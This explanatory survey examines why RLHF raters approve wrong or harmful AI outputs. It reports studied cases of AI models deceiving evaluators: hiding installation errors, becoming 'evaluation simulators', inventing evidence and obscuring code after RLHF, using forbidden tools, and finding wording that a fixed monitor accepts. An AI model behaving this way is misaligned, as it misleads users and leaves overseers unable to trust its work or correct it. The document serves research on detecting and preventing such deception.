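In the first setting, RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the agent should stop because CUDA will probably fail. But a suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF selects a policy that makes the attempt and leaves the errors visible, which is called overjustification.

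In the first setting, RLHF finds the best policy once the rater is suspicious enough (p above 5/6), but no level of suspicion fixes the second. There, an agent that suppresses errors either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as an agent that stopped, so suppressing errors always looks better to the rater than stopping. Standard RLHF therefore cannot learn to stop if the CUDA installation has a chance of success above zero but below one in three.

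In the second task, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so it doesn't show a successful NumPy installation. A verbose option also records successes, but it carries a penalty of r because the rater doesn't want to read the long output. If the log shows Python but doesn't mention NumPy, the rater believes with probability t that NumPy was installed without a log entry. The next table again uses r = 1, with a 50% chance of success.

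| After installing Python | True value | Apparent value, t = 0.9 | Apparent value, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | **5.5** | 1.5 |
| Try NumPy, default log | **3** | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Try NumPy, verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The default installation is best, but the agent doesn't learn it from either kind of rater. A trusting rater teaches the agent to stop without attempting the installation and still get credit for it, because stopping leaves the same log as a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible error. A distrustful rater teaches it to produce the unwanted output.

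Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training agents on the choices of a simulated rater. In the CUDA task, the agents switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicted, and in the NumPy task they did so in all but four settings. Because the simulated rater followed the same formula, these results confirm the algebra but are not evidence about how people rate.

### How much rests on the assumptions

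The proof of Theorem 4.5 does not depend on the logistic form of the choices. It needs only that training maximises how good the behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues use the logistic form to show that RLHF learns G_obs, and they call it an optimistic assumption because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. They also give a case that no rule of choice can solve. Two outcomes, b and c, look the same to the rater, and a third, a, looks different. The agent's best action usually leads to c but occasionally leads to a. Whatever the rater chooses, b and c receive the same learned reward. If that reward is higher than the reward for a, the agent aims for b, which it can reach reliably. If it is lower, the agent aims for a, so it never has a reason to aim for c.

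Assuming a single rater with a single belief is a stronger simplification. In the failed installation example, suppose that 70% of raters never suspect hiding and 30% are certain of it. Their average suspicion is 0.3, which would be enough to deter a hidden failure if one rater held it. But about 73% of the trusting raters and about 2% of the suspicious ones would choose the empty log over the visible error. The empty log would therefore win 52% of the comparisons. Since comparisons don't record how strongly a rater prefers an option, the raters who understand what happened have no extra influence.

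Theorem 4.5 also describes a policy that maximises J_obs completely. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy weakens the effect but does not reverse it. With p = 0.1, hiding the failure scores 0.5 higher on J_obs. For the optimal policy under a penalty of strength τ, this multiplies the odds of hiding by exp(0.5/τ), which is about 1.6 when τ = 1 and about 150 when τ = 0.1.

The model assumes that the rater's observations depend only on the state of the environment, which makes it too favourable to RLHF because the agent cannot tell the rater that all went well. Lang and colleagues mention an assistant that manages someone's savings and reports gains that do not exist, but they leave such cases out of the analysis. Chat assistants and software agents routinely report on their own work, which gives them an easier way to look good than editing a log.

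### What remains unknown when the rater's beliefs are known

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes that the rater saw everything. A developer who knew what behaviour the rater believed had occurred could correct for this assumption by treating the rater's approval as approval of that behaviour. Lang and colleagues asked how much of the true return this correction would recover.

Their Theorem 5.2 states that even unlimited comparisons determine the return G only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, written ker B ∩ im Γ. B is the table of the rater's beliefs, which converts true returns into expected ones. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater observes. Γ adds up the rewards of individual states, and its image, im Γ, contains every set of returns that state rewards can produce. A change in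 both sets is a possible change in what the rater wants that would not alter any of their choices. If zero is the only such change, the rater's choices determine G up to a constant.

In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the values the rater assigns to the two cases. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of success with errors suppressed and subtracting 100 from the value of success with errors logged does not change any choice probability. An agent trained on the altered values would suppress errors, even though the developer had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

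In the NumPy task, the rater's feedback determines the value of a quiet success, even though a quiet success and an early stop produce the same log. The rater also judges three other logs: a visible failure with Python, a visible failure without Python, and an empty log. Because rewards add up, these three judgments determine the value of stopping after Python, which is 1. If t = 0.9, the rater values the shared log at 5.5, so 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x = 5.5, where x is the value of a quiet success. This gives x = 6.

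Lang and colleagues tested this correction in the four settings shown above, again with a simulated rater.

| Task and rater's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the rater's beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, p = 0.5 | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, p = 0.9 | Tries CUDA, logs errors | Stops | Stops |
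| NumPy, t = 0.9 | Stops | Default installation | Default installation |
| NumPy, t = 0.1 | Verbose installation | Default installation | Default installation |

The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard RLHF found it in none. But the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. The CUDA task is ambiguous in both of its settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one to luck. In another example, some of the returns that fit the rater's choices lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does, so a correct model of the rater's beliefs does not guarantee an improvement.

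The correction also requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which a developer can only estimate. Theorem 5.4 shows that, for tasks without ambiguity, small errors in this estimate cause limited errors about what the rater wants. If the assumed beliefs differ from the true ones by at most a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most ρ times the size of the true return times a factor that depends on B.

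That factor can be large. In the NumPy task, if the developer assumes t = 0.8 when it is really 0.9, the inferred value of a quiet success is (5.5 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 6.6 instead of 6, and the agent still chooses the default installation. If the developer assumes t = 0.2 when it is really 0.1, the inferred value falls to (1.5 − 0.8)/0.2 = 3.5, and the agent chooses the verbose installation. Both assumptions are off by 0.1, but the second rater thinks quiet successes are very unlikely, so their choices contain little information about how much they value one.

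### Simpler models of what raters believe

People do not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states, and no developer could list those probabilities for a realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead uses the rater's beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is simple, valid or insecure. The return is the sum of a behaviour's features, each weighted by how much the rater likes it. The rater's feedback is the same weighted sum, but over the features the rater believes are present. This model also covers a rater who sees all of the behaviour but does not understand it.

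In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater scores four blocks of code. One is valid but contains a security vulnerability that the rater misses. The other three have no vulnerabilities, so vulnerabilities never affect the rater's scores. The feedback is therefore compatible with any attitude to vulnerabilities, even liking them. They then add a fifth block, also valid and vulnerable, in which the rater notices the problem. The difference between the scores of the two vulnerable blocks shows how much the rater dislikes a vulnerability. The rater still misjudges the first block, but a developer who knows that can work out its correct value.

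In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the rater believes the examples have. Raters can therefore misjudge some examples, as long as they recognise each important feature in enough examples to separate it from the others and the developer knows which examples those are.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the developer know the rater's exact beliefs. One belief model *covers* another if, for anything the rater might value, it can reproduce both the true returns and the rater's feedback. A developer can use a covering model with more features than the rater has, provided each of the rater's features is a weighted combination of the model's features. If the covering model has no ambiguity, any reward that fits the feedback under that model gives the correct return. However, a covering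 model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the developer may need more varied feedback to remove it.

They propose building covering models from large pretrained AI models, since interpretability research has found that simple linear maps can turn the internal activity of language models into features that people recognise. The proposal, which they did not test, depends on the pretrained model representing the rater's mistakes as well as the facts, and their theorems do not show that it would. The theory also assumes that the developer knows the rater's exact score for each example, so it leaves out the noise and inconsistency of real feedback.

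### Asking the system, or adding observers

Instead of modelling the rater's beliefs, developers could let the rater question the system about what it did. This only helps if the system answers honestly. Training a system to report its beliefs about things people cannot check is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on doing this through feedback.

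An answer is truthful here if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system itself considers most probable. The two coincide for a sufficiently capable and well-informed system, but rewarding correct answers may still fail to train honesty. An *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator will believe, can earn the same rewards. Suppose a system learns to say whether code is correct, and an engineer labels all the training examples accurately. An honest system and an evaluation simulator give identical answers during training, but they differ later on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

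Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem for evaluators who make mistakes during training and another for those who don't. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every robustly capable system (one that does as well as possible under any change in its circumstances) becomes an evaluation simulator, because reproducing the mistakes earns more reward than honesty. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or an evaluation simulator, and both earn the same rewards.

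The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but gives no probability of failure. It also assumes that the training method does not favour any one system over others that perform equally well, so it does not cover a method that favours honest systems on other grounds, such as their internal workings. The first theorem is more relevant to RLHF, where raters do make systematic mistakes. It implies that asking the system a question will not recover what the log left out if the same raters reward the answer for sounding right.

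*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an evaluator by the groups of inputs it cannot tell apart. Any verdict based on what the evaluator perceives must be the same for every input in a group, however careful the evaluator is. An additional monitor therefore improves the evaluation only if it can tell apart two cases that no existing monitor can. For example, if a log omits a failed installation, a second rater who reads the same log cannot find the failure, but one who tries to run the program can. Several observers together can also tell apart more cases than any of them can alone.

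Mahran mainly addresses tests of what AI systems can do, and the theory covers only whether an evaluator can draw a distinction at all, not lapses of attention. A second rater reading the same log can help if the first one overlooked information, but not if the log lacked it.

### Training a monitor alongside the agent

In November 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, proposed a way to train agents when the evaluator sees only the outcome. They add a monitor, which is a language model that reads the full record of the agent's actions. The monitor accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the verifier, checks the accusation against the record. The agent's payoff is:

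R_obs − λV

R_obs is the reward for how the outcome looks, V is the verifier's score for the accusation, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor's payoff is V, which is +c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report of no deception, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. Training the monitor and the agent together lets the monitor adapt when the agent finds a new way to avoid detection.

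Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, the agent is honest at every equilibrium if an honest optimal policy exists and the expected penalty for deception exceeds the advantage deception gains from evaluation error. The penalty condition is stricter than necessary. In the earlier illustration with p = 0.1, hiding a failure gains 4.5 from evaluation error but looks only 0.5 better than showing it, so any penalty above 0.5 would deter it. With an imperfect verifier, the result still holds if the error in the verifier's expected score is always less than c/2 and the penalty is still large enough.

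The tests covered three small language models in three settings. In SearchQA, agents answered questions with access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. In WebShop, they bought products in a simulated shop that had two restricted tools. In the role-playing setting, a user asked the agent about its hidden motive or about a mistake no one else knew it had made. Ordinary reinforcement learning led all three models to use the forbidden tool in more than 99% of SearchQA episodes. The table compares the new method with the best result among the alternatives, which included other monitoring methods and the model before training.

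| Agent | SearchQA: success without the forbidden tool | WebShop: success without restricted tools | Role-playing: deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.2% (best alternative 21.3%) | 67.2% (17.2%) | 6.3% (60.4%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.8% (27.6%) | 79.7% (15.6%) | 9.4% (22.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% (37.6%) | 85.9% (80.5%) | 7.2% (18.1%) |

The advantage is large for the two smaller models. For Qwen3-8B in WebShop, a version of the method whose monitor did not learn came within about five points of the full method, inside the reported margins of error. With a fixed monitor of another design, deception in the role-playing setting fell at first and then rose sharply, because the agent found wording that the monitor accepted, and training reinforced it. With the new method, a monitor smaller than the agent worked about as well as one of equal size.

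The tests do not establish that the verifier meets the theorem's condition, which requires its error to stay below a limit for every possible record. Li and colleagues estimate the error from average rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected accusations. By that measure, all three verifiers they tried had errors below the limit, one of them only just. A verifier that was accurate on average but always wrong about one kind of deception would fail the condition, and training would push the agent towards that kind.

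The method also requires the monitor to have a complete record. It suits cases where the information exists but the rater has no time to look at it. If the record omits some of an action's effects, the monitor and the verifier are in the same position as the rater with the empty log.

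## Controlled tests in which raters approve wrong or harmful answers

The theorems on partial observability concern idealised raters. To find out how often real people approve bad work, researchers ask them to judge answers to tasks with known solutions and count the wrong answers they accept.

Raters may approve a wrong or harmful answer because they weren't shown the evidence against it, because they lacked the time or skill to use that evidence, or because the harm hasn't happened yet. The first problem can be addressed by showing raters more, the second by helping them judge, and the third by asking them later. Most experiments involve more than one of these causes, which makes it harder to tell which remedy would have worked.

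### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

The standard example of missing evidence is the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Christiano and colleagues fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for raters to estimate depth, according to OpenAI's post announcing their work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

This is an anecdote from 2017, and OpenAI gives no error rates. The fix suggests that missing depth information was the cause, since the researchers changed what raters saw but not the training method. However, they could make the fix only because someone had noticed that raters were being fooled.

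### Confident wording

Raters can also miss errors that are in plain view. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes factual mistakes harder to notice. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions had the models sound cautious and uncertain, sound authoritative and persuasive, use simple language, or use complex language. Some answers had no style instruction.

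Paid raters from Prolific, an online platform for research participants, marked the errors in each answer. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers also examined 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Style instruction | Factual errors found by raters | Factual errors found by researchers | Misrepresented the request: raters | Misrepresented the request: researchers |
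|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the raters found fewer. In the assertive answers, raters reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found. The researchers' figures are rough, because they were testing their own hypothesis and had only 300 answers, or about 60 for each of the five styles. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore only two or three answers. The gap between raters and researchers is too large for these limitations to explain.

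The raters could check facts but had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies that the median rater spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. Hosking and colleagues think that trained and better motivated raters would do better.

Another group of raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered this score much less than refusals did. The scores also correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive an answer seemed. Good answers may tend to sound assertive, so the correlation does not prove that raters reward assertiveness. Either way, a reward model fitted to these scores could learn to treat assertiveness as a sign of quality.

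### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Hosking and colleagues asked models to sound confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing without such an instruction. It compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.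 The researchers had trained both groups and dismissed people who were careless, cheated or agreed with the model blindly.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a task-specific reward fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on a general reward fitted to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

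| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, so the rise in approvals is close to what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If correctness had not changed, nearly all the additional approvals in the programming case would have gone to wrong programs. As a share of all answers, approvals of wrong answers would have risen by about 11 percentage points with the task-specific reward, while approvals of right answers would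 have fallen by about 5.

Raters used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort does not explain their higher error rate. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setup, so the increase was not caused by a few gullible people. With only ten raters, though, the increase in errors on programming was barely significant (p = 0.049).

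The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterward the inventions were more relevant and the arguments more consistent. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests. One program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF was also wrong, passing 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

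The question-answering results apply more to hurried raters than to careful ones. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, and more than half the time after the model was trained on the task-specific reward. The decline in programming is more informative because raters there were more accurate to begin with and had tools for checking answers.

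### Weak raters or a weak reward?

To test whether the imperfect reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models on an accurate one. Programs earned a reward only if they passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, and answers to questions only if they were correct. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than with the imperfect reward. Reinforcement learning's tendency to make outputs misleading therefore depends on the reward.

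The comparison is cleaner for programming than for question answering. Both programming rewards came from tests and differed only in how thorough the tests were. In question answering, the accurate reward did not depend on the argument, so the model was not trained to persuade. Its arguments were often unconvincing, and many raters said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as disapproval. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from worse arguments rather than a better reward.

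It is harder to tell whether the raters or the reward model were at fault. The programming reward used no human judgments, but the researchers built into it a weakness they had observed in people. The reward's scores tracked the raters' verdicts almost as well as another rater did (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63 between raters). The programs then fooled people who wrote their own tests. This suggests the weakness is at least partly a human one, since an error found only in the reward would have raised the model's score without raising human approval.

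In question answering, missing evidence may also have contributed. The task-specific reward was based on judgments from a study of debate, in which AI systems argue for rival answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that the judges in such studies have mostly not read the stories the questions are about. Wen and colleagues list the question, options, answer and argument as the reward model's input, but not the passage. A reward model without the passage can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and a developer could fix that without finding better raters.

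A stricter test would train two reward models of the same kind, one on hurried judgments and the other on careful ones. If only the hurried judgments led to misleading outputs, the rating conditions would be at fault. Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' skill or the time raters had, and they name differences in skill as a question for further work.

Wen and colleagues used seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the percentages are out of date. But the problem does not depend on a model's size, because it arises when the reward does not penalize certain errors and raters miss them too. The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The technique had worked almost perfectly on a model that another group had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these programs it did little better than guessing.

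### Helping raters with AI-written critiques

The main reply to these results is that a second model can help raters by pointing out possible flaws. The rater then has to confirm a flaw, which is usually easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and news. Some raters worked unaided, while others saw eight critiques by a language model and could adopt or edit them. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that a person had planted, and the writers of these summaries later judged which of the raters' criticisms were valid.

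| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| False alarms per summary (calculated) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The critiques helped raters find more flaws without making their criticisms much less reliable. But false alarms increased along with valid points, and raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Raters found something to criticise in 54% of the model's own summaries without help and 78% with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

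OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that evaluating a summary is not a hard task, since it takes people only about ten minutes. It also reports that the models were better at recognising a bad summary than at explaining what was wrong with it. A model's critique may therefore leave out a flaw that the model could have detected.

McAleese and colleagues studied a harder task, reviewing computer code, and trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write the critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to improve CriticGPT's critiques. The planted bugs gave raters something definite to look for, and raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug.

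CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On natural errors, which an earlier rater had already noticed, judges preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' in 62.8% of comparisons. They preferred reviews that contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help to unaided reviews in 60.4% of comparisons.

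CriticGPT's reviews also included imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's reviews did. Contractors who edited its reviews removed some of these, so the edited reviews had fewer than CriticGPT's alone but more than those people wrote unaided. CriticGPT can find more real bugs by writing longer lists, but longer lists also include more false bugs, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

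They also ran the critic, without its usual search through many candidate critiques, on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged, and because reading a criticism may incline a contractor to accept it.

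Critiques did not help significantly in the experiment that measured accuracy most directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to identify the correct one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

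Neither group of researchers tested the critiques on a system trained to satisfy raters who already have a critic's help, which is where critiques would matter most. Such a system earns a reward for any error that both the critic and the rater miss. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. They also acknowledge that, because of the cost, they did not train a policy on the improved judgments.

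Stronger models could make errors easier or harder to catch, because both their critiques and their answers improve. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to point out. The models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than this difficulty grew, but the pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as arithmetic. Four years later, those models are far behind current ones, and the researchers saw no strong reason to expect the trend to hold in general.

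### Ratings before the outcome

Even a critic that reads an answer carefully may be unable to predict its consequences. People often rate advice at the end of a conversation, before acting on it. Chat applications were collecting such ratings before OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable update of GPT-4o in 2025. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much ratings change once people learn the outcome.

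Researchers trained two shopping chatbots from the same language model. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer learned what they had bought. 200 people each used one of the chatbots to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

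| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the product lacks the required feature and 0 if the person buys nothing. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. For instance, someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 scores about 0.77. People liked both chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who relied on immediate ratings would have had no reason to avoid the worse one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction did not correlate significantly with true utility.

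The study shows that people can be satisfied with advice they will soon regret. It is weaker evidence about what models learn from human feedback, because the training ratings came from a larger language model playing the customer. Liang and colleagues checked this model against people by asking them which of two shops they preferred in ten scenarios, and the model's choice matched the majority's every time. But a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

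The study also mixes delayed consequences with missing evidence. Whether the television had 8K resolution was already settled when the customer rated the chatbot, and a rater with the product list could have caught the lie. A course recommended for its effect on someone's career would be a clearer test of delayed consequences, because nobody could look up the result on the day of the advice.

Liang and colleagues simulate consequences because waiting for real ones is slow and exposing people to harmful ones may be unethical. After the simulated customer decides, a language model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator sees it before giving a rating. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims about the product, so the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by raising false hopes. In one set of training runs, this raised true utility from −0.71 to +0.18, or to +0.12 when the chatbot's own,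 weaker model simulated the outcomes.

The simulation also has to reach far enough ahead. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that a reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t, where γ is below 1. If the evaluator sees N steps beyond the present one, Liang and colleagues show that the comparison between two courses of action can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

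With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference between two courses of action is 10. After 10 simulated steps, the comparison can still be wrong by about 3.1, and after 50 steps by about 0.05. Advice whose effects appear late therefore needs a long simulation. These error limits assume that the simulated outcomes are accurate.

Even in hindsight, raters may not learn about the products they didn't choose. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only a $950 model was suitable, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher and could confirm that its racks were adjustable, but learned nothing about the cheaper one.

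## Studies of the effort of judging and its effect on labels

Many raters in the controlled tests had only a few minutes per answer and missed errors that more checking would have revealed. Other researchers have studied the effort of judging and whether labels get worse when raters put in less.

### Questionnaires, timings and runs of labels

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people complete after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers often average the six ratings into a score out of 100. The score measures how hard the whole session felt, so it cannot show which items were hard. It also cannot show whether accuracy fell, since people may work harder to keep it up.

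Software can log response time for every item without a questionnaire. But a slow answer may come from careful thought, a long text or an interruption, and a fast answer may come from an easy choice or a careless rater.

Researchers also look for runs of identical labels. A rater who marks nine texts in a row as neutral may have stopped reading them. However, runs can arise by chance, especially when one label is common. If labels come in random order and label i has a share p_i of the total, the average run is about 1/(1 − Σp_i²) labels long. That is 2 for two equally common labels, and about 3.1 if one of the two makes up 80%. Runs can therefore get longer because the material has changed, even if the rater is judging in the same way as before.

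### Caution, speed and accuracy

The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes how a choice depends on the evidence and on the person's caution. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of it. A person compares two options by gathering evidence, which starts at zero, drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, and fluctuates randomly along the way. When the evidence reaches +a, the person chooses the better option, and when it reaches −a, the worse one. So v is the strength of the evidence, and a measures caution, because a person with a higher a waits for more evidence. The model gives:

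P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The unit of time is arbitrary, and the time needed to take in the options is added separately.

| Strength of evidence, v | Caution, a | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
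| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

With weak evidence, the rater takes longer and is still barely better than chance. Halving caution on the clear pair in the first row lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points but cuts decision time by 70%, which is tempting for a rater paid per item.

The raters in the last two rows are equally accurate, but one has strong evidence and hurries, while the other has weaker evidence and weighs it carefully. The formula for P(correct) is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2av, so a developer who sees only the choices would fit a gap of 1 to both raters.

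Caution helps only if the evidence favors the correct label. An answer that contains a convincing mistake can make v negative. With v = −0.5, raising a from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy from 27% to 12%, because the rater gathers more of the same misleading evidence. More time would help only if the rater used it to find different evidence, for example by writing harder tests for a program. This is consistent with the study by Wen and colleagues, in which raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and made more errors.

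### Response time as a sign of preference strength

When a preference is strong, nearly every choice goes the same way, so it is hard to tell from the choices how strong it is. With a = 1, doubling v from 2 to 4 raises the share of choices for the better option only from 98% to almost 100%, but it cuts the mean decision time from 0.48 to 0.25.

Li, Zhang and colleagues use this to measure preference strength. They score each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average score by the average decision time, which by the formulas above gives v/a. For one person with steady caution, this ranks preferences correctly by strength. It is less reliable for comparing different people. In the table, the hurried rater with v = 1 scores 2 and the careful rater with v = 0.5 scores 0.5, a fourfold difference when the evidence is only twice as strong. Methods that average response times over different people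 have to account for differences in caution.

To test the idea, Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then ran learning algorithms on simulated versions of those participants. Algorithms that used response times identified a participant's favourite option more reliably than those that used choices alone. The simulated participants followed the model exactly, so the simulations do not test whether real raters do. The researchers also warn that response times may be unreliable when crowdworkers' attention varies.

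*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that, among similar comparisons by the same rater, faster choices reflect stronger preferences. The method groups comparisons by rater and text length, ranks each group from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. If a rater chooses A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds, training favours rewards for which both gaps are positive and r(A) − r(B) is larger than r(C) − r(D). If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

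With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the ordinary fit using 61% to 83% as much data. It did poorly with real response times, which came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language models' answers, with four judgments for each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the workers' other tasks obscured the decision times, since they also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justified their choices. Variation in reading time is another problem, and grouping by length removes only part of it. The log also doesn't record when a worker was distracted.

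Agreement among the four raters was a better sign of preference strength. Using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points and matched the ordinary fit with about 30% fewer pairs. But it required more judgments in total, since 70 pairs with four judgments each require 280, while the ordinary fit used one judgment for each of 100 pairs. Asking workers whether their preference was clear or slight raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

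### Fatigue in long labelling jobs

Fatigue is easier to isolate in text labelling than in live training, because no agent is learning. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three native Setswana-speaking students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in a short training round and seven batches. The students could label a tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

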